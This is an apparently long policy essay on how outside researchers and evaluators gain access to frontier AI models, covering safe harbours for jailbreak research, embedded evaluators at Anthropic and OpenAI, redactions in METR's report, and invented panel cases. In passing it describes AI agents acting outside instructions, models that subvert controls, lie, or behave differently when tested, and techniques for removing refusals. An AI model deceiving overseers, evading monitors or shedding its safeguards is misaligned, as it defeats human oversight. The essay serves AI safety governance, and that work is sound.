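A researcher can skip the programmes and buy an ordinary account, but its terms may forbid her experiment. OpenAI's terms of use have barred users from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy has barred jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, unless the company authorises it beforehand. These rules make sense against criminals, but they also cover a researcher testing how easily the restrictions fail. Automated systems may suspend her account because her requests look the same as an attacker's.

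In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. The company banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. He could still publish his results, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, because he had already saved the images.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not punish good-faith safety research. The legal part would rule out lawsuits against researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first and not harming other users. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension, which is harder because a company would have to tell researchers from attackers. They suggested letting trusted outside bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least giving suspended users a proper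 explanation and an appeal. More than 100 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter in favour.

One objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Computer security has long faced this problem. Many software companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. Attackers who claim to be researchers still break the law if they steal data. But some AI answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, are dangerous as soon as the model gives them, so a safe harbour would need to exclude or closely supervise tests that could produce them.

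A safe harbour would protect critics better than any access programme because the company would not choose who is covered. But it would apply only to what a customer can reach. A researcher who wants to see a closed model's activations or examine how the company trained it would still need the company to grant access.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the largest developers promised to give some outsiders access. The promises followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished products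 and how it trains its models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

Amodei compared admitting outside evaluators to banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named, has over the company. The criticism is fair because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, though a company that expelled its evaluators soon after promising to admit them would at least have to do so publicly.

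On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on what would make the promise credible. Besides the evaluators' independence, it asked companies to:

- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
- let evaluators be open about their methods, findings and access, and speak directly to the company's board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through lawsuits or loss of funding
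- give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data

The letter's demand about retaliation addresses what happened to the Ad Observatory. The letter also said that embedding should add to, not replace, broader access for independent researchers. Three days later GovAI, a research institute, recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

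Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It was also holding early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

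OpenAI's version, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four would study alignment or safeguards, meaning whether models try to do things their developers do not want and whether anyone would notice.

Apollo Research had the broadest task of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team would look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal them.

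METR would look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors had missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR would set its own priorities within the agreed run and access. It could also sample checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. This is close to weight access, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

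Transluce's project was smaller. Its staff would spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, using a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce employee and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It would also decide any request for more access. Transluce could take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

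Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo could speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached its team, Apollo had to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

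This last rule may matter more than the missing Slack access. An outside assessor would most like to meet an engineer who is worried about a training run and has not told her managers, but under this rule her employer would hear about the meeting. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

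Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of promises that AI companies had signed, without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. The comparison with Anthropic supports his criticism. Both companies chose their own evaluators, but Anthropic gave METR general access to its tools and staff, while OpenAI gave its assessors separate, limited tasks.

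Neither company has created a way for university researchers to apply. Embedded evaluators mostly test claims about a developer's safety. Someone who wants to study, for example, how models represent other people's beliefs would gain nothing from either arrangement.

### What chosen evaluators leave out

Facebook closed the Ad Observatory's accounts, and Midjourney banned Southen more than once. Each company cut off someone who was producing unflattering findings. These actions are documented, but the companies' motives are open to argument, particularly Facebook's.

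The claim that evaluators become timid when a developer chooses them is harder to establish. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators, cannot address their hope of future access. An evaluator who expects not to be invited back after a harsh report may soften it without being asked. Bak-Coleman's example is hypothetical, so it shows how this pressure could work but not how often it does.

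The best evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the study's design and some of its judgement calls. It let any company withdraw silently until that company approved the use of its private information. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

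Dropping a weak claim is ordinary good editing, but the other concessions harmed readers more. If a fifth company had joined the study and then left, readers might never have known. They also got no comparison of the four rivals, which is what a customer or regulator would most want from such a study. The companies did not need to make threats to get any of these concessions.

METR's November report on Anthropic, by contrast, reached a strong conclusion. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. The report led to calls for new regulation. But it was a weak test of independence, because Amodei had already been arguing in public that AI was moving too fast. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with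 the conclusions (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A report that contradicted its host's public position would be better evidence of whether evaluators feel free to disagree.

Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This will show some of the pressure on evaluators who are given access. To learn whether developers pass over their harsher critics, outsiders would also need to know which organisations asked for access and were refused.

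## Who may hold back a finding before publication?

METR chose to leave some weak but unflattering claims out of its spring report on four developers. Often, though, a researcher wants to publish a finding and someone else has the right to stop her.

The word "review" is used for two different powers. Output checkers look only for anything that could reveal a person's record. Prepublication review gives a data holder, sponsor or developer the right to see the findings first and, depending on the contract, to delay, cut or block them. A contract that promises only output checking can also grant prepublication review if its wording is loose enough.

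### A check that ignores the conclusion

Suppose the economist studying care leavers wants to publish a table of how many are in work in two districts. The true figures are these:

| | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 48 | 64 | 112 |
| Not in work | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| All | 55 | 95 | 150 |

The 7 is below the Department for Education's minimum of ten, so she has to hide it, along with enough other figures that a reader can't recover it by subtraction. If she hides only the 7, the 48 and the 31, a reader can still take 64 from 112 to recover the 48, and then the 7. She has to hide all four figures in the middle of the table and leave only the totals. A reader can then work out that between 0 and 38 care leavers in North are out of work, which is too vague to expose anyone but also useless for comparing the districts. She would probably do better to merge North with a neighbouring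 district and publish the larger counts.

The check does not depend on whether the department likes the result. A researcher could do the arithmetic for a table herself before submitting it, and different checkers would give nearly the same answer. Maps and complicated statistical models require more judgement, but the question is still whether someone could learn about a person from them.

The rule against releasing small counts can hinder critics. A study of how a service treats a very small minority may have to omit its most damaging figures, even when the rule is properly applied. Pooling several years of data often makes the counts large enough to publish.

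Some services check outputs and also require approval to publish, which for OpenSAFELY comes from NHS England. This requirement is harmless if officials only confirm that the paper kept to its approved purpose, but it would be a veto if they could object to the conclusions.

### Sponsors and departments

Medicine has the longest experience with sponsors who want a say over results. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to avoid agreements that limit their access to a study's data or their freedom to analyse and publish it independently. In 2001 its members announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication.

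Contracts have often given sponsors more control over publication than the editors would like. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995, and reported in *JAMA* in 2006 that 40 of them constrained publication. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues studied a larger and slightly later group in *PLOS Medicine* in 2016. Of 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 let the company disapprove manuscripts or at least review them. That figure overstates the problem, since a right only to review is fairly harmless. The lack of disclosure is more worrying. About three quarters of the published papers did not mention the agreement, so readers could not tell whether a sponsor had been able to object.

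The maker of Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions, under a contract that barred publication without the company's written consent. She found the drugs equivalent. *JAMA* accepted her paper and scheduled it for January 1995, but the company attacked the study's methods and invoked the contract, and she withdrew the paper. The journal published it in April 1997. A sponsor can nearly always present its objection as a scientific one, and sometimes the objection will be right, but the veto kept anyone outside from judging this one for two years.

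Governments also delay findings. England's Troubled Families programme paid councils to help households with problems such as unemployment, truancy and crime, and ministers said it had turned around nearly all of the almost 120,000 families in its first phase. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research used official records to compare these families with similar ones outside the programme, and found no consistent evidence that it had made a difference. In August 2016 the BBC reported that the department responsible had held the evaluation back. The department said there was no final report yet, and published the work that October. In December, Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, criticised the delay.

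The department had commissioned that evaluation, so it controlled the date. A researcher accredited under the Digital Economy Act has her own duty to publish, which makes such a delay much harder. An evaluator inside an AI company is in a position closer to the institute's, because the company decides whether to let her in and usually writes the first draft of her contract.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

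In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

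The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect often overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

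Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve reports from new firms until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting the power to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers about large cuts.

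These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's own answer confirms the main point for new firms, because a right to sign off a report includes a right to refuse. Anthropic did not say which firms it meant. Accenture, which began this work in September, seems to fit the description, and it is also the evaluator with the closest business ties to Anthropic.

Reuters also saw a contract under which, according to Stan, developers let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan does not name the developers that use it. These terms would be far more generous than those METR worked under that autumn.

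### What METR saw and what it could print

METR's assessment of 5 November, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is the best test so far of how these promises work in practice. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to records that no outsider had seen before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes:

- metrics from several stages of training
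- the computing power used for training in each domain
- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- analyses of how much AI speeds up the work
- forecasts of how a future model would score
- interviews with staff

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

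Anthropic, however, had the right to redact any non-public information. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the right covered nearly all of the evidence. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR used that right in a notice at the top of the assessment, where it wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that the table, or a note at the relevant point in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

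Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

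The headline finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled shows the effect of the cuts most clearly. Most of the METR team accepted this figure, which compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. But the 1.9 figure assumes a particular spread of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR found that other assumptions could bring it down to 1.1 or up to 2.9, and that the data gave little reason to choose between most of them. The public data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration and with a near tripling. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence it could not publish.

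Using the public data, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a rate about 1.6 times the old one. The disagreement is moderate, and METR might be able to settle it with the private evidence. The public data made this check possible but were not enough for outside readers to take it further.

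METR reported that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, which may be the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to regulate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been published without them.

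### Did the cuts flatter Anthropic?

Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed evidence because it was embarrassing. METR had already criticised the company publicly in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It judged that the evidence there did not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published both its original review and the version it updated after Anthropic responded, so readers can see what changed.

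METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could say this because it had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A doubling is part of the test for "dramatic" acceleration in the company's own safety policy. The public statement was defensible, but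 it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

This is a good argument for letting someone outside read the full text. It also shows why a clause about unflattering findings is not enough. The public version of the document sounded more reassuring because it lacked a qualification in the other version, and nobody had to suppress a finding for that to happen.

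Redactions have also become more consequential. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato, answering a reader's question, wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. The change probably has more to do with the subject than with stricter attitudes. Evidence about whether a model behaves dangerously has little commercial value, while evidence about how fast a company is improving its models, and why, is among its most valuable secrets.

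### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the unredacted METR safety report by 4 December or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White wrote that the company could not provide the omitted material because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Her letter gives one reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one.

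Byrne replied to White the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given, because rivals would learn nothing from a document that a committee kept confidential. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, or that MPs would need specialist help to make much of training metrics, but it has not yet made either argument publicly. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, though Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal. Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

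### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its four months inside OpenAI, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and one on tests, internal use and detection. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, each report will state its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are better on paper than METR's arrangement with Anthropic because they rule out one motive for redaction, but the difference may be small in practice. A company that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence for it,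 and the published terms do not say who decides whether a claim of confidentiality is genuine.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning about a training run, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could prevent Apollo from publishing the claim by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

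The rule has a legitimate purpose, which is to keep evaluators from publishing gossip as fact. But journalists and auditors normally do this without the subject's confirmation, by finding a second source or attributing the claim to an unnamed member of staff. The drug trials suggest that Apollo's right to report a refusal is valuable, because readers of the trial papers rarely learned that a company could have objected.

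### Verdicts and evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish much more than their verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. An evaluator who announces that a company has passed is therefore offering an opinion. She says outsiders must trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

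She argues that publishing the evidence would show rival developers how others handle problems such as monitoring, since they learn about each other's work mainly from the public record. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain much less than company staff from faster development, join the argument about safety standards. Outsiders could judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

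Cotra concedes that evaluators will have to accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. She cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as a good result because it described the methods and left out only the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she can.

The November assessment fell well short of that standard. Cotra, who did not work on it or see the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders lack most of the evidence that would help them decide between these two views.

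The case for secrecy is stronger than it first looks, because commercial and safety reasons both support it here. If the danger is that AI is improving too fast, a public account of how the leading company speeds up its research would add to the danger by helping everyone else go faster. Even a list of bottlenecks that turned out not to matter would save a rival from spending money on them. Anthropic also says that some of the information could help malicious actors, and that evaluators with deep access can inform the public without exposing all of it.

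A company would probably also show evaluators less if it had no right to cut anything, and METR would then have based its conclusions on less evidence. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and spent its credits, and in May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but described both incidents as near misses.

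These are good reasons to withhold training recipes. They are weaker reasons to withhold ratios, trends and ranges, which could show that progress had doubled without showing how. They don't justify keeping the full text from everyone outside the company. Commercial and safety motives would also lead to the same redactions, so readers cannot infer the motive from the cuts, and someone would have to read the removed text to judge it.

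### Terms that separate protection from censorship

A contract can keep the protection and remove most of the opportunity for censorship, and the cases above suggest what it would need.

The company would be able to cut material from a report only on grounds named in a fixed list. The list might include personal data, other companies' secrets, instructions that would help an attacker, and specified technical details such as the size of a training run. It should not include "any non-public information", because that covers everything. The company would also have to accept the smallest cut that protects the listed information, much as the economist merges two districts instead of abandoning her table. If a metric is secret, METR could publish how much it rose, or a range.

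Deadlines matter because a delay can have the same effect as a veto, as it did for Dong. In 1999 NIH advised universities that a sponsor's review should normally delay publication by no more than 30 to 60 days, which gives the sponsor time to file a patent. METR's assessment appeared a week after its access ended, so a slow review was clearly not the problem there. A 60-day wait would be too long in AI because the company may have replaced the model by then. A two-week limit would be more sensible, with no reply from the company counting as consent.

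METR and Apollo have already won the right to disclose cuts. That right should cover every cut and the reason for each, since a right to mention only large cuts would let the company dispute which ones are large. Evaluators should also be free to keep earlier drafts and publish the difference, as METR did in May, and to withdraw a conclusion if the remaining text no longer supports it.

There is still no outside arbiter. Transluce can take disagreements to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving them with managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment. British freedom of information law has a more independent procedure. A public body that withholds a document as commercially sensitive must show that the public interest favours secrecy, and the Information Commissioner can read the document before ruling. A tribunal can then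 hear an appeal, partly in closed session if necessary. The law does not cover private companies, but a contract could copy the procedure.

An arbiter for AI reports would need to know whether a detail would help a rival, and most people with that knowledge work for a developer or recently did. It would help that the arbiter would only have to decide whether a passage falls under a listed ground and whether a smaller cut would be enough. The arbiter could also set an expiry date for each redaction. Training metrics that are valuable in November 2026 may be of little use to a rival a year later, and publishing them then would let outsiders check whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

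## How would a panel judge a project that needs model weights?

No independent panel yet decides which outsiders may study the internals of a frontier model. Such a panel could start from the UK panel's questions about public benefit, merit, feasibility, risk and ethics.

Public benefit and merit mean much the same for models as for records. Feasibility also depends on the developer, which may lack the staff or software to provide what a researcher wants. The assessment of risk changes most, because the panel has to consider theft or alteration of the model as well as privacy. Ethics committees mainly protect people who take part in a study, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model are not participants and have no chance to refuse.

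Weights also raise four questions that have no close equivalent for records:

- What is the least access that would answer the research question?
- Would a model whose weights are already public do instead?
- Could the work produce a dangerous method or an altered model?
- Who keeps what the project makes?

A dangerous method and an altered model need different controls. A method for removing a model's refusals spreads through publication, so the panel has to decide in advance what the team may publish. Someone would have to take a copy of the altered model for it to spread, so its controls should cover whose machines store it and when it must be deleted.

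### How much access is enough?

Because different fields need very different access, Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommended a "research API", an interface that would let outsiders run deeper experiments than ordinary customers can. A panel would need a more detailed vocabulary to decide what each team may do through it.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluator's access in terms of what she can do to the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long her access lasts. They define three levels of access.

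At Access Level 1 she can query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning. The developer also gives her basic facts about the training data and safeguards. Level 2 lets her fine-tune the model on her own data, control how it picks its words, and see the probabilities it assigned to them. Level 3 adds full access to activations, more powerful kinds of fine-tuning, and the developer's internal test reports. She gets at least 20 working days at Levels 1 and 2 and longer at Level 3.

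None of the access levels includes a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can provide even the deepest access through an interface or at their offices. They think developers could offer Level 2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the levels fit other research badly. A team that only wants to read activations would need Level 3, which also includes fine-tuning tools and confidential reports it has no use for. Charnock and colleagues say companies can mix levels, so a panel would do better to approve individual items than a whole level.

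The other scheme covers what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The matrix sets types of access against types of security failure. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of attack, and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps, and "low" that it contributes little. These are some of the ratings:

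| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its approval | Medium | Not rated | High |

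A panel can use the matrix to decide which precautions to ask about. A team that only reads a model's internals needs protection against theft and leaks, and if the team changes them, there must also be a reliable way to end its access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

Applying the ratings mechanically would mislead a panel in two ways. Hurel and colleagues count both retraining and temporary changes to activations as changing the internals, but only retraining leaves behind a new model that somebody could steal. They also rate what an attacker could do with the access, but not the danger of an honest researcher's published results, which the panel would have to judge separately.

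The three applications that follow are invented.

### Invented application: a university team looks for deception

A university team wants to know whether a closed frontier model's activations show when it is lying to a user. The team plans to train a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether a reply is a lie, and asks for a copy of the weights for a year.

The public benefit is plain and the method is established, so the panel would spend most of its time on the copy of the weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) ran almost this experiment on four open-weight models. They trained probes on up to 3,000 replies, varied how much of each model the probes could use, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means separating every lie from every honest reply.

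Giving a probe the layer of activations nearest the model's output added 0.13 to its score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 replies scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 replies and no activations. This suggests the team needs some activations, but probably not all of them, and certainly not the weights. For one of the four models, Mistral, scores kept improving as deeper layers were added, so the panel should not fix the number of layers permanently.

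The team could build the probe on an open-weight model, and the panel should expect it to have done so already. That would not show whether the probe works on this particular model, because models differ in ways that matter here. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of its own models for signs that they had treated a situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that behaves differently when tested could make a lie detector look better or worse than it is.

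The panel should approve the project without giving the team a copy of the weights. The team would work through an interface on the developer's machines, starting with access to the last few layers and requesting more if those were not enough. It would have to test the probe on kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data. In Goyal and colleagues' study, probes with full access averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds, so a paper that reported only the first figure would badly overstate the result. The team would publish its code and scores, but probes fitted to the closed model would stay with the model.

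Members could reasonably disagree about letting the team alter the model's activations. The researchers need to do this to show that a pattern causes lying rather than just accompanying it, but the same technique can switch off refusals. A workable compromise is to allow temporary changes, log them, and exclude prompts about weapons and cyberattacks.

Panel members might also disagree about whether to publish the probe. A developer that trained its model until the probe stopped flagging lies might end up with a model that lies in a way the probe cannot detect. This risk is a reason to warn developers against training on the probe, but a weak reason to keep it secret, since other teams need to know how it works to find its faults.

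### Invented application: a non-profit fine-tunes a model on biology

A biosecurity non-profit wants to fine-tune a frontier model on specialist biology papers, then measure how much better it becomes at tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. The non-profit argues that a thief who stole the weights would fine-tune the model in the same way, and that the public should know the result.

The question is important, and studying an open-weight model would not answer it, because the point is to measure this model. But much of the answer may be available without fine-tuning. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave the non-profit several versions of one model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards, which let SecureBio measure what the model knew without altering it. SecureBio also found that an early version with the outer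 filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

Fine-tuning would still give evaluators useful evidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that it brings out hidden abilities and so gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. They also cite the AI Evaluator Forum's recommendation that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever customers can. If customers can't, the main remaining threat is theft of the weights, and the panel would need to ask how likely that is.

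The panel should approve the project in stages. The non-profit would begin by testing a version without safeguards on the developer's machines and report the results privately. It could move on to fine-tuning if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if the early results come close to a level that would change the decision to release it. It would do any fine-tuning on machines with no internet connection, using training papers that a biosecurity specialist had checked.

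Hurel and colleagues also suggest logins that expire automatically and a duty to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours, and both safeguards fit this case. The public report would give the size of the improvement only as a broad range and leave out the tasks and the training recipe.

The developer should delete the altered model when the tests end, and the non-profit would confirm the deletion. The non-profit would keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train future models to do well on them or to refuse exactly those requests. Deletion makes the result harder to check, so a government laboratory could hold the recipe for altering the model in case someone needs to repeat the work.

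The panel would disagree most about this application. One member might refuse to approve any project whose purpose is to make a model better at helping with weapons, even if the resulting model exists only briefly. Another would answer that refusal leaves the public dependent on the developer's own estimate. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on how much the panel trusts the developer's security. A panel should not decide this without a biosecurity specialist.

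Time could also be an obstacle. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. That gave it 15 working days, five fewer than the minimum Charnock and colleagues propose. Adding a fine-tuning stage to a schedule like this would mean rushing the experiment or delaying the release, and the panel cannot delay a release.

### Invented application: a start-up tests its monitoring product

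A start-up sells software that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when the model seems about to break its instructions. The company wants to train and test the software on a frontier model. It would publish a two-page summary and keep the improved product.

The start-up's profit is not a reason to refuse a study that has value of its own, as this one could. Few outsiders can tell whether such monitors work, and a developer has little reason to publicize that a rival product beats its own. But outsiders would also learn little from a two-page summary written by the seller.

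The figures a buyer needs depend on how rare real violations are. Suppose one reply in 1,000 breaks the model's instructions, and the software catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 violations and raise 999 false alarms. More than 90% of its alarms would be false, even though the start-up could truthfully advertise 95% detection.

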